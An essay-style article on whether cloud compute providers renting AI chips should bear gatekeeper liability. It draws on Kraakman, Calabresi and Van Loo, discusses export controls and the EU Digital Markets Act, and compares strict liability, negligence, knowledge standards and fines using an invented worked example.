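# Gatekeeper liability and cloud compute providers

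## Gatekeepers and the business of renting compute

Gatekeeper liability subjects a private party to legal penalties or damages for failing to prevent someone else's wrongdoing. Banks face it when customers launder money, and airlines when passengers arrive without the required travel documents. Lawmakers and scholars are now asking whether it should also apply to compute providers, which rent out computing power, particularly the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

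Suppose a company in Singapore rents 4,000 AI chips for ninety days and uses them to train a model for a purpose that the law forbids. The state can punish the renter, the compute provider, or both. The provider broke no rule itself, but it owned the machines, took the rent and could have refused. The renter is the natural target, but it may be a shell company with a few months' cash and directors beyond the reach of any court, and by the time anyone notices, the training is over and the model has left the country. The provider is easier to punish because it has buildings and a bank account. However, it may not have known what its machines were being used for, and if it had refused, the renter might have signed with a competitor the same week. Much of the argument over gatekeeper liability, in computing as in banking, is about whether the gatekeeper could have detected the wrong and whether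 its refusal would have prevented it.

### Who answers for what

Legal scholars call the renter the primary wrongdoer, meaning the person who commits the wrong. The landlord is a gatekeeper, a private party that can prevent a wrong by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Reinier Kraakman, the Harvard law professor who named gatekeeper liability, asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from but might be able to prevent. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without the right to work. Liability turns such people into "de facto cops on the beat", and it normally comes on top of punishment for the wrongdoer. In the Singapore case, then, the state would usually still punish the renter even if it had fined the landlord.

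Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) credits Kraakman with the distinction between gatekeepers and whistleblowers. A whistleblower tells the authorities, who may or may not act, while a gatekeeper acts itself by refusing service. Banks have both duties. A cloud firm that reports a suspicious customer but keeps serving it is acting only as a whistleblower. If it closes the account without reporting the customer, it is acting as a gatekeeper, and the police may never hear of the case.

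Much of what people want from compute providers is closer to reporting than to refusing service. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, describes four roles for them: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records that policymakers can use, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against violators. Only enforcement is gatekeeping in Kraakman's sense. Records and verification provide the information a gatekeeper needs, and a law could require them while leaving the state to decide whether to cut off a customer.

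Employers are also liable for wrongs they did not commit, but on a different ground, which is control. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) describes vicarious liability as the absolute liability of one party for the misconduct of another whose activities the first party directs, so an employer is liable however careful it was. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) recounts how American courts came to ask whether the hiring party controlled, or had the right to control, the particular act that did the harm. Merely paying an independent contractor is not enough to make the hiring party liable.

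A compute provider does not direct its customers' work, and the customers it would police are the ones who pay it. *The New Gatekeepers* treats this dependence on clients as a real weakness in older gatekeepers such as auditors, whose clients can respond to a refusal by taking their business elsewhere. A large company that polices its own contractors is in a stronger position, because it is the customer and can ruin them by leaving. In this respect a compute provider is like an auditor, although a client that has built its systems around one provider's tools will find it expensive to leave.

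The line between employer and gatekeeper is less firm than these definitions suggest. Kraakman likens the gatekeeper's power to withhold goods or services to the employer's threat to fire. Van Loo shows that US regulators have made large firms answer for businesses they do not own. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to monitor and punish app developers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told banks to watch the call centres and debt collectors they use. Van Loo adds that a duty to police outsiders may itself lead a court to see the firm as their principal, the legal term for the party in the employer's position. A court could in theory see a cloud firm that must watch its customers the same way. The risk looks modest, though, because a cloud customer, unlike a bank's call centre, is doing its own business.

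### The other meaning of "gatekeeper"

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to keep digital markets fair and open to competition, uses the word "gatekeeper" in a different sense. According to *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a critical brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a company must meet three conditions to be a gatekeeper under the Act. It must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, run an important gateway through which businesses reach end users, and hold an entrenched and durable position or be likely to gain one soon.

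In a press release of 25 June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure meet this description, although neither reaches the Act's numerical thresholds. It pointed to their turnover and investment, how costly it is for customers to switch, and the large share of new AI demand that stays within their ecosystems.

The Commission planned final decisions for November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). Designation would give the two companies six months to comply with the Act's duties. They could not favour their own products, and they would have to work with rival services and let customers move their data out. These duties protect customers and competitors from the cloud firm, whereas gatekeeper liability uses the cloud firm to protect outsiders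 from its customers. The DMA requires powerful companies to keep access open, but a liability rule sets out when a company must refuse access, whatever its market power. An operator with one small data centre is therefore a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense if a wrongdoer needs its machines.

The difference also shows in the objections to the Commission's view. ICLE argues that a business with an application on AWS is buying an input, much as it buys electricity, and does not reach its customers through AWS. *The DMA meets the cloud* (Zoboli 2026) calls this the "gateway problem", since the cloud firm supplies a business that in turn serves the public. The objection may well cause the Commission difficulty in court, but it has no force against gatekeeper liability, because an input that the wrongdoer cannot do without is the right thing to control.

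The two policies interact in one way, because rules that help lawful customers switch providers should also help a customer refused by one provider find another. The effect is probably small for a renter who planned to leave within ninety days and has built little that is hard to move.

### What providers sell, and to whom

Compute providers sell access to similar chips in several forms. A customer who rents a bare machine gets a whole physical server and installs all the software, including the operating system. With a virtual machine, the provider's software divides a server so that several customers can each run what looks like a separate computer. Both are forms of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. In a managed service, the provider runs more of the software. It may train a model on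 the customer's data, or host a finished model that customers query over the network.

Generally, the more of the software a provider runs, the more it can see of what its customer is doing. The Singapore company would probably want IaaS, because a secretive customer would rather run its own software. It would probably also want the chips wired closely together, because a large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of them.

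Three large general clouds hold most of the global market for cloud infrastructure. Zoboli puts AWS at about 29 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, Azure at about 20 percent and Google Cloud at about 13 percent. These figures cover cloud infrastructure of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to who holds the AI chips. Specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave do little besides rent out such chips. Resellers rent capacity from an owner and rent it on, sometimes through a chain of other resellers. They complicate any liability rule because the owner of the machines may know only the reseller, while the reseller knows the customer but does not run the machines. A law that puts a duty on "the provider" has to specify which of them it means.

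A provider can reasonably find out more about a customer when the deal is larger. At an assumed price of three dollars per chip per hour, renting 4,000 chips for ninety days costs about 26 million dollars. For a sale that large, salespeople meet the customer, lawyers negotiate, somebody checks that the customer can pay, and the provider reserves hardware long in advance. Large customers often sign what Zoboli calls committed spend agreements, which require them to spend a minimum amount, sometimes over several years. At the other extreme, a person with an email address and a payment card can open an account in minutes and rent one small virtual machine for a few dollars a day. The provider learns only a name that may be false and a card number that may be stolen. A careful background check could cost more than the provider will ever earn from the account.

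Such a check is the core of a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a business to establish who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and why it wants the service. Banks have long had this duty. The idea has entered computing largely through export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, administers in the United States. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added a "red flag", a circumstance that should make a seller stop and ask questions. It applied to anyone supplying IaaS to help train certain advanced models for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in certain countries. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

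A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows exporters to obtain licences to send certain chips to China on several conditions. One is that the final recipient runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A data-centre operator in China that receives the chips therefore acts as a gatekeeper for American export law.

### The wrongs to prevent

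Breaches of export controls have drawn most of the legal attention. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced computing items to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country, wherever the company itself is located. So if the Singapore renter has a Chinese parent, nobody may ship it the 4,000 chips without a licence.

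According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), cloud companies built their compliance work for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. On that understanding, a cloud provider that rented computing power to a company barred by export controls from buying the hardware might have no wrong to prevent. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, when it still needed approval from the Senate and the President.

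Cyberattacks launched from rented machines pose nearly the opposite problem. Criminal law in most countries has long forbidden breaking into other people's computers or flooding a website until it fails. But an attacker needs few machines, often ordinary ones, and can rent them on a stolen card and abandon them before the victim complains. An attack may also look like legitimate work. Security companies scan networks for weaknesses every day with their clients' permission, and a provider can't tell from the traffic whether a client has given it.

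The last wrong on the usual list is AI development that breaks safety rules, such as training a very powerful model without the tests or reports the law requires. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that compute providers should be enlisted here, because rules such as the EU's AI Act and US Executive Order 14110 need someone who can verify compliance and respond to violations. Its case study is the US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A training run that a US developer had to report under the order in 2024 no longer needed that report a year later, even though the chips and the danger were the same.

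That episode exposes an assumption in most gatekeeper theory that the law has already defined the misconduct. Kraakman's accountant has to spot fraud that the law already defines. Export controls, where they apply, and computer-crime laws likewise define violations for a compute provider to look for. The law often doesn't define dangerous AI development, or it covers only the paperwork around a model and leaves open whether anyone may train it. A provider that must refuse "unsafe" projects under such a law has to write the rule as well as apply it, and the risk of liability gives it a strong incentive to write the rule broadly and turn away lawful customers. Legislators can avoid this by basing the rule on something a provider can measure, such as the amount of computing a project uses, but they then have to accept that this is only a proxy for the danger.

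## When gatekeeping works: the conditions in legal theory

A clear legal definition of a wrong does not by itself justify holding a bystander liable for failing to stop it. In 1986, Kraakman set four conditions for such liability, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes and applies to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Second, private incentives to block it must be missing or too weak. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer prefers or what alternatives the market offers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

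The idea grew out of company law. In *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984), Kraakman asked when the law should punish a company, when its managers, and when outsiders such as its accountants and lawyers. Kraakman's 1998 encyclopaedia entry draws on that work to point out that an employee who does great harm at work risks at most a job and limited assets, so in practice the company pays. A company can supervise and discipline its staff, but an outside accountant can do little except refuse to sign. This is why the 1986 conditions depend so much on whether a refusal works.

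### Wrongs that punishment does not deter

Punishing the wrongdoer comes first because it is usually cheaper. It involves only one defendant and puts no burden on lawful customers. It fails when the wrongdoer is too poor or too hard to catch. A rational fraudster compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a fraud would bring in $5 million and the police catch one such fraudster in ten. The fine has to exceed $50 million to deter the fraud. But if the fraudster is a company with only $2 million, its expected penalty can't exceed $200,000, however large the fine. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

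Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the police can find and arrest them. *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), points out that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the courts' jurisdiction, so it often can't reach foreign adversaries or anonymous users. The paper also cites research finding that the certainty of punishment deters crime far more than its severity. If so, a legislature can't make up for a low chance of capture just by raising the penalty.

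In 1997, for example, the No Electronic Theft Act allowed American prosecutors to charge people who wilfully shared copyrighted works online, even if they sought no profit. Enforcement budgets and priorities did not change to match, and Zittrain reports that the law alone did not bring infringement back down to its level before computer networks.

Kraakman limits gatekeeper liability to serious misconduct because gatekeeping costs money and inconveniences people who have done nothing wrong. For petty wrongs that are hard to police, lawmakers may do better to change the rule to fit how people behave. Some serious wrongs don't call for gatekeeper liability either. If the wrongdoer is rich, known and within reach of the courts, a heavy fine may well be enough, and making the gatekeeper liable would mostly add a second defendant.

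Sometimes a gatekeeper would refuse a wrongdoer even if no law required it. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006) criticises the conventional view that a gatekeeper compares its fee with what it expects to lose, through liability or a damaged reputation, by letting the misconduct happen. When the expected damage to reputation alone outweighs the fee, liability adds paperwork but little deterrence. Private incentives are weakest when the harm falls on strangers. A landlord checks whether a tenant can pay, because the landlord bears the loss of unpaid rent, but has much less reason to check whether the tenant will run a fraud from the premises. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct itself. They still lose their fee if they refuse the wrongdoer.

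The requirements of weak private incentives and cheap detection can conflict. A firm that already screens its customers for its own purposes can screen for the state at little extra cost. Zittrain finds that in early American disputes over defamation and online pornography, regulators intervened only where they saw intermediaries already filtering. But a firm that already screens also needs the least legal pressure to do so. The strongest candidate for liability is probably a firm that already collects the necessary information but has no reason of its own to use it to protect strangers.

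### Gatekeepers who can and will refuse

Wrongdoers will look for a careless supplier. If nineteen out of twenty suppliers refuse a wrongdoer and the twentieth accepts, the wrong still happens and the nineteen have only lost a customer. A refused customer's move to another supplier is called displacement.

Displacement is least likely where there is only one supplier. Wan argues in *Monopolistic Gatekeepers' Vicarious Liability for Copyright Infringement* that gatekeeper liability is generally undesirable when the gatekeeper lacks the right and ability to control the infringement. But a monopolist in an essential service can still deter infringers by threatening to shut them out. A law that binds every supplier, including newcomers, could have much the same effect without a monopoly. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the established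 ones may simply shift activity to less scrupulous providers.

Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers reliably prevent misconduct may be too strict. A wrongdoer who has to spend months finding another supplier, or pay twice the price, may give up or make a mistake that the police notice. Delay matters a good deal if the wrongdoer has a deadline, but very little otherwise.

A gatekeeper that could stop wrongdoing may not want to. Laby distinguishes independent gatekeepers such as auditors, who are supposed to judge the client neutrally for the benefit of outsiders, from dependent ones such as lawyers, who are supposed to promote the client's ends. Drawing on social psychology, Laby argues that dependent gatekeepers are worse at gatekeeping because they are unconsciously biased in the client's favour. Vague law makes this worse by leaving them room to conclude that what the client wants is allowed.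 If Laby is right, higher penalties will help less than the conventional view predicts, because a lawyer who sincerely believes that the client's deal is lawful will not expect to be penalised.

Employers, one of Kraakman's own examples, have a plainer conflict of interest. American law relies on them to confirm the immigration status of the people they hire, but an employer who wants cheap labour has little reason to check workers' papers carefully. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a 2006 article, describes the efforts to enlist employers as a chronic failure. It proposes giving other people, including victims, informants and even the wrongdoers, incentives to monitor whether gatekeepers do their duty. That might work, but it adds the cost of another layer of enforcement.

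### Finding the wrong at a reasonable cost

A gatekeeper must also be able to tell wrongdoers from everyone else. Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers, ten of them wrongdoers, and uses a check that catches nine in ten wrongdoers but also wrongly flags two in every hundred lawful customers. The firm will refuse nine wrongdoers and about 200 lawful customers. If six of the nine wrongdoers then find another supplier, the check has prevented only three wrongs, and the firm has also borne the expense of checking everybody. That might be reasonable for stopping bombings but absurd for stopping film piracy. Lawful customers can go elsewhere too, so easy switching makes the check less harmful as well as less useful.

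Kraakman counted the costs of gatekeeping to innocent third parties, which Zittrain describes as friction in the gatekeeper's relationships with others. Liability tends to increase these costs. A firm loses one fee by turning away a lawful customer but may face a fine many times larger for accepting a wrongdoer, so a cautious firm will refuse anyone who looks doubtful. Turning away lawful customers to avoid the risk of liability is called over-refusal.

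Some rules also discourage the detection they are supposed to encourage. Kraakman summarises 1994 work by the law professor Jennifer Arlen on companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring helps such a company prevent crimes, but it also produces evidence that prosecutors can use against the company when crimes happen anyway. The company may therefore monitor too little, or not at all. A gatekeeper that is liable only for what it knows has a similar reason not to monitor.

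*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to counter this "head-in-the-sand" approach. Gatekeepers would have to report to the authorities at a lower threshold, early in a transaction. Those that reported would be immune from later actions as long as they continued to act in good faith. Whether detection is affordable therefore depends partly on the liability rule the legislature chooses.

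No rule will help if the gatekeeper has no means of monitoring. Kraakman's entry cites a 1984 argument by the legal scholar Alan Sykes that holding employers liable when they can't monitor may even reduce safety, because careless employees then expect to face less liability themselves. The same could happen with a gatekeeper if its payment reduced what the wrongdoer had to pay.

### Bouncers and chaperones

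How much a gatekeeper can detect depends partly on how long it deals with the wrongdoer. Kraakman distinguished bouncers from chaperones. Bouncers, in Zittrain's summary, refuse to deal with people who look bad on some simple measure. Chaperones have a deep and continuing relationship with a client, so they can monitor the client's conduct closely and influence it. A shop assistant who asks for proof of age before selling alcohol is a bouncer, and a company's regular law firm is a chaperone.

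A bouncer's test is cheap to apply, and the bouncer refuses people before they do any harm. But the test has to be simple, and it will miss people who have false papers or who start to misbehave only after they are in. A chaperone sees more and has options besides refusal, such as persuading the client to change a plan. But chaperoning costs more, and working closely with a client can produce the bias that Laby describes. The same business can be either, depending on its duties. In Zittrain's example of an online message board, an operator who had to screen every message for defamation would be a chaperone, and would need to understand the messages and judge whether they were true. An operator who only removed messages after a complaint, or closed the accounts of people who kept posting them, would be closer to a bouncer.

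At sign-up, a compute provider is a bouncer. It can compare a name with a list of barred parties, check a payment card and ask who owns the company. In a $26 million deal like the Singapore company's, it can ask much more, but it still has to base its decision on what the customer chooses to show.

The provider's role during a training run that lasts months is harder to classify. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that cloud firms already measure their customers' use closely, in units such as chip-hours and energy, because they bill for it. They can also revoke access in real time, much as a bank freezes an account. So the provider has a long relationship with the customer and a stronger sanction than most chaperones have. But it may lack the understanding of lawyers and accountants, who come to know their clients' businesses and whose job is to know the rules that apply. A firm that rents out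 bare machines may know little beyond how heavily the chips are being used.

Such a firm might be better described as a bouncer who stays in the room. It can repeat its simple checks and cut customers off at any time, but it doesn't follow what they are doing. A provider that runs the training software for its customer is closer to a real chaperone. Cutting a customer off also achieves less the later it happens. If the provider cuts off the Singapore company on day 60 of 90, the company has already received two-thirds of the computing.

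### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the sum of what accidents cost and what it costs to avoid them. One way to do this is to hold liable the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Suppose sparks from a railway's engines start fires that destroy $100,000 of crops a year. The railway could prevent the fires with $5,000 of spark guards, while the farmers could prevent them only by leaving $30,000 worth of land unplanted. If the railway has to pay for the fires, it will fit the guards.

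The principle of placing liability on the cheapest avoider seems to point away from gatekeepers when a wrong is deliberate, since a criminal can avoid a crime at no cost by not committing it. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that, for AI, the principle may favour focusing on end users who intentionally misuse a system. The argument for gatekeeper liability applies when liability will not deter the user, who may be judgment-proof or abroad. Lawmakers then need the cheapest avoider among the parties who will respond to the threat of liability. They therefore have to ask whether penalties deter the wrongdoer, as Kraakman's conditions require, before they compare costs.

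Even for accidents, people disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. For unpredictable failures of this kind, they lean towards developers and deployers. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they think joint and several liability may be appropriate. That rule lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the parties, so each has a reason to prevent it.

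*Mapping AI Policy* divides the AI industry into seven stages and places cloud providers at the second, after chip designers and manufacturers and before the companies that deploy AI applications. Intervening at an early stage offers control over people whom the courts can't reach, because a few firms own infrastructure that everyone needs. But firms at those stages know less about how customers use AI, and many harms depend on the use. For example, a model that can write ordinary marketing can also write a phishing email. Early intervention therefore suits harms that a firm can recognise without much context, and Curl and Rozenshtein concede that these are rare. Closing an account costs a provider very little apart from the lost fee, but finding out which account to close may cost a great deal, and a fair comparison of costs has to include both.

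### Firms that police other firms

Kraakman and Calabresi were mainly concerned with preventing harm at an acceptable cost. A main concern of Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* is the power a gatekeeper gains over the people it checks. Van Loo uses the term "enforcer-firm" for a large company that regulators require to police other businesses, as they did with Facebook and the banks. In other industries, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department require BP to audit offshore oil platform operators, and the Food and Drug Administration expects drug companies such as Pfizer to make sure that their suppliers and outside laboratories follow its safety guidelines.

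The method is much the same in each industry. The company writes a right of inspection into its contracts, and when it finds a violation it has to pressure or punish the other business. It therefore makes rules, investigates and imposes penalties, which is normally a public agency's work. An American agency usually has to publish a draft regulation and consider the public's comments, but a company that drops a supplier has no such duty. Van Loo thinks judges are unlikely to overturn these arrangements, and warns that the system will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority" if regulators design it badly.

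Van Loo also sees advantages in enforcer-firms. They often sell directly to the public, so they may respond to public concerns more readily than auditors do. Agencies already supervise them, and continuing to do so is easier than overseeing a new category of firms. Governments have also conscripted businesses before, and this was crucial to introducing the personal income tax. But Van Loo declines to endorse the model because it is too new and too little studied.

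Laidlaw makes a related criticism, that Kraakman's approach treats the people gatekeepers screen only as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights. Laidlaw is writing about internet companies that control what people can read and say, and a firm that rents out raw computing power is further removed from public debate. The criticism still partly applies to such a firm, because a customer it refuses may have done nothing wrong and may never learn the reason.

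The state can misuse the arrangement too. Curl and Rozenshtein note that officials with broad authority to cut off computing could use it against companies the governing party dislikes, or as leverage for purposes unrelated to AI safety. They add that close monitoring could expose customers' trade secrets, such as training techniques. Kraakman's conditions can account for the harm of a mistaken refusal, but they don't specify who may challenge it.

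### Questions for each case

Kraakman's conditions translate into four questions, and Van Loo's warning adds a fifth. A case for gatekeeper liability requires a yes to each of the first four, though in practice the answers are often matters of degree.

1. Is the wrong serious, and do workable penalties on the wrongdoer fail to deter it?
2. Does the gatekeeper lack a strong enough reason of its own to block the wrong?
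3. Will the gatekeeper refuse, and will its refusal stop the wrong rather than send the wrongdoer to another supplier?
4. Can the law induce the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost, counting the lawful customers it turns away?
5. Who reviews the gatekeeper's decisions, and how can a refused customer challenge them?

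## Choosing the liability rule, with a worked example

Lawmakers who decide to make compute providers liable must also choose what the liability depends on. Under strict liability, a gatekeeper pays for the harm whether or not it took care. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Under a knowledge standard, it pays only if it knew of the wrong. A safe harbour protects a gatekeeper from liability if it follows stated steps. Lawmakers can also set a fixed fine for gatekeepers that neglect a duty, such as checking their customers, even if no harm follows.

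### An invented contract

Every number in this example is invented. A contract will earn a compute provider $2 million. There is a 0.1% chance that the customer will misuse the machines and cause $5 billion of harm to strangers, so the expected harm is $5 million. Screening the customer costs $200,000 and catches 80% of misuse. It also leads the provider to refuse 2% of lawful customers by mistake, which costs it an average of $40,000 per contract in lost earnings.

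Screening therefore costs $240,000 and reduces expected harm by $4 million. The provider's earnings then cover the screening and the remaining $1 million of expected harm, with $760,000 left over, whereas without screening the expected harm exceeds those earnings by $3 million. A good rule would get the provider to screen and then sign.

The table shows how two providers would respond if they cared only about money and the courts made no mistakes. The dollar figures are the expected harm per contract that victims bear without compensation.

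| Rule | Provider with $100 million | Provider with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Does not screen; $4.9 million | Screens; nothing |
| Negligence | Does not screen; $4.9 million | Screens; $1 million |
| Knowledge standard | Does not screen; $5 million | Does not screen; $5 million |
| $3 million fine for not screening, with a 10% chance of detection | Screens; $1 million | Screens; $1 million |

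### Strict liability and the provider's assets

Under strict liability, the large provider faces the whole expected harm, so it pays $240,000 for screening to save $4 million. The small provider can't lose more than the $100 million it has. If it doesn't screen, its expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $100,000. Screening would reduce the expected loss to $20,000, so the provider would spend $240,000 to save $80,000. A provider with less than $300 million in assets, the break-even point, won't screen, however high the damages.

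So a gatekeeper can be judgment-proof too. The small provider can also charge less, because it has to recover only $100,000 per contract, while the large one has to recover $1.24 million to cover screening and the $1 million of liability that remains. Strict liability could therefore push customers of every kind towards the providers least able to pay for a disaster. Lawmakers could require every provider to hold insurance, since an insurer that might have to pay $5 billion would probably insist on screening, but it isn't clear that any insurer would accept a risk of that size.

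Strict liability can drive away lawful customers even when the gatekeeper can pay. Hamdani (2003) argues in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover their expected liability. If clients differ in their intentions, the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding ones. Suppose the large provider adds $1.24 million to its price. A university that could barely justify the old price will leave, while a criminal who expects to make $50 million will stay. If half the lawful customers leave, the chance of misuse among those who remain roughly doubles, and so does the provider's expected liability per customer. The provider then has to raise its price again.

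Hamdani recognises that liability also leads gatekeepers to monitor their clients, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) works out when a higher price removes the wrongdoers. In its model, a platform charges firms for access to its users. Harmful firms gain more from each deal than safe firms do, but they cause harm more often. The platform can raise its price or pay for audits that detect some harmful firms.

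The result depends on whether the courts can collect more than a threshold amount from a firm that causes harm. That threshold is the difference between harmful and safe firms' gains divided by the difference between their chances of causing harm. Suppose a harmful firm gains 12 from a deal and causes harm half the time, while a safe firm gains 10 and causes harm a tenth of the time. The threshold is then 2 divided by 0.4, or 5. If the courts can collect more than 5, access is worth less to harmful firms than to safe ones, and a high enough price keeps the harmful firms out. If they can collect less, the safe firms leave first and the platform has to rely on audits. The amount courts can collect from a shell company that rents chips and then disappears is well below any such threshold, so the main reason to make compute providers liable is that they would then screen their customers.

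Hua and Spier also find that the best level of platform liability can be less than the full harm. If each harmful event costs victims 40 and the courts can collect nothing from the firms, the platform in this example should pay 36. At 40 it would audit too much, because it ignores the profits that blocked firms lose. This result depends on counting a harmful firm's profit as a benefit to society. A legislature that gave no weight to the profits from a cyberattack would set the figure at 40. The model also puts no limit on the platform's assets, so it doesn't cover the $100 million provider.

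### Partnoy and Coffee on limiting the bill

Two American law professors, Frank Partnoy and John Coffee, have tried to make strict liability affordable for gatekeepers in the securities markets. Partnoy's 2001 paper *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* proposed abolishing the defence that a gatekeeper had investigated its client carefully. Partnoy thought the defence led gatekeepers to spend money on work that mainly protected them in court, and made disputes about their behaviour expensive. Each gatekeeper would instead agree in advance to pay a percentage of any fraud damages its client paid. The law would set a minimum, perhaps between 1% and 5%.

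Coffee also favoured strict liability, but wanted to cap it at a multiple (for example, ten times) of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the client. He worried that liability without such a cap could bankrupt a gatekeeper, since 10% of a $50 billion loss is $5 billion. He also worried that the few large audit firms would not compete to accept more liability than the legal minimum.

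Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replied that a cap based on revenue reflects what the gatekeeper earned, regardless of the harm. For the same fee, a gatekeeper would owe as much for a fraud that did $100 of harm as for one that did $100 million, so it would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. Charging a suspicious client more would also be harder, because the higher fee would raise the gatekeeper's cap. On the risk of bankruptcy, Partnoy noted that securities class actions at the time settled for an average of roughly $15 million to $25 million. Ten times the average audit fee of $1.3 million was $13 million, which is not much less, so the two schemes would differ mainly in which cases cost gatekeepers most.

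Partnoy's argument about incentives is stronger, but neither Coffee's cap nor Partnoy's minimum suits a rare and enormous harm. Suppose the $2 million in the invented example is the profit on a $26 million contract like the Singapore company's. Coffee's cap would be $260 million, and Partnoy's highest minimum, 5% of $5 billion, would be $250 million. Both are below the $300 million at which screening becomes worthwhile, so even a rich provider would not screen. A 6% minimum would be just enough. But Partnoy's percentage applies to what the client actually pays for the harm, and a shell company pays nothing. A version for compute providers would have to apply the percentage to the harm instead.

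### Negligence and safe harbours

Under a negligence rule that requires screening, the large provider can either pay $240,000 to screen or risk an expected $5 million in damages. It will screen and owe nothing, so victims bear the $1 million of expected harm that screening doesn't prevent. Because screening now removes all of a provider's expected liability instead of four-fifths of it, the assets a provider needs for screening to be worthwhile fall from $300 million under strict liability to $240 million. That threshold returns to $300 million if courts excuse a provider whenever screening would have missed the customer who caused the harm.

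The two rules also affect which contracts a provider accepts. Suppose a contract with the same risk earns the provider $1 million and screening costs $220,000. Under negligence, the provider signs because it keeps $780,000. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it declines to avoid an expected loss of $220,000. Declining is the right decision unless the contract is worth at least $220,000 more to the customer than its price. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find a similar pattern in a model of platforms, where both rules lead to efficient precautions but differ in how many consumers take part.

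Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what care was reasonable, which is hard when the technology changes quickly. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, bring together the economic research on this for lawyers. More victims will sue under strict liability, because they don't have to prove fault, while negligence produces fewer but longer cases. Spier and Van Loo would generally use a fault-based rule, and consider strict liability for activities that stay very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. The standard example is blasting with explosives. Renting out chips is hard to classify, because nearly all of it is harmless but a fifth of the expected harm in the example remains after screening.

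A provider may not know in advance what a court will consider reasonable, especially if the court is judging after a $5 billion disaster, and may respond by collecting paperwork. Andrew Tuch writes on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that one recognised flaw of gatekeeper liability is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

A safe harbour removes the uncertainty by listing the steps that protect a provider, but it gives the provider little reason to do anything else. Suppose the law would otherwise impose strict liability, and the only listed step is a $10,000 name check that catches 10% of misuse. The large provider will run the check and do nothing more, leaving $4.5 million of expected harm. The small provider will run it too, because spending $10,000 lets it avoid an expected loss of $100,000. Any provider with more than $10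 million in assets would do the same. Lawmakers must therefore choose between a demanding list that only rich providers will follow and a short list that nearly everyone will follow but that catches little.

### The reward for not looking

Under a pure knowledge standard, a provider that doesn't screen never learns of any misuse, so it is never liable. Screening would cost it $240,000 and bring no legal benefit, and the results could become evidence against it, as in Arlen's account of companies that monitor their staff. Rich and poor providers alike will therefore choose not to screen, and victims will bear the full $5 million of expected harm.

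Spier and Van Loo see a related mistake in early American cases about online services, where courts asked whether the service had edited what its users posted, which let a company use its own inaction as a defence. They think courts should ask what the company has the technical and financial capacity to prevent. Legislators can also widen the definition of knowledge, as US export law does by including awareness that something is highly probable. A wider definition helps when a provider ignores an obvious warning, but much less when it has arranged its business so that no warnings reach it.

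The standard does benefit lawful customers, because a provider that isn't liable for what it doesn't know about has no reason to question them or turn them away. It can also work well when someone else detects the harm and tells the provider. Spier and Van Loo accept that liability that begins only after notice may be appropriate where a platform would have particular difficulty detecting the harm itself.

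### Fines for failing to screen

The small provider ignores strict liability because the penalty is rare and far larger than it can pay. A fine for failing to screen can be smaller and much more likely, because the regulator doesn't have to wait for a disaster. It can inspect the provider's files and fine it if nobody checked the customer, even if the customer turned out to be harmless.

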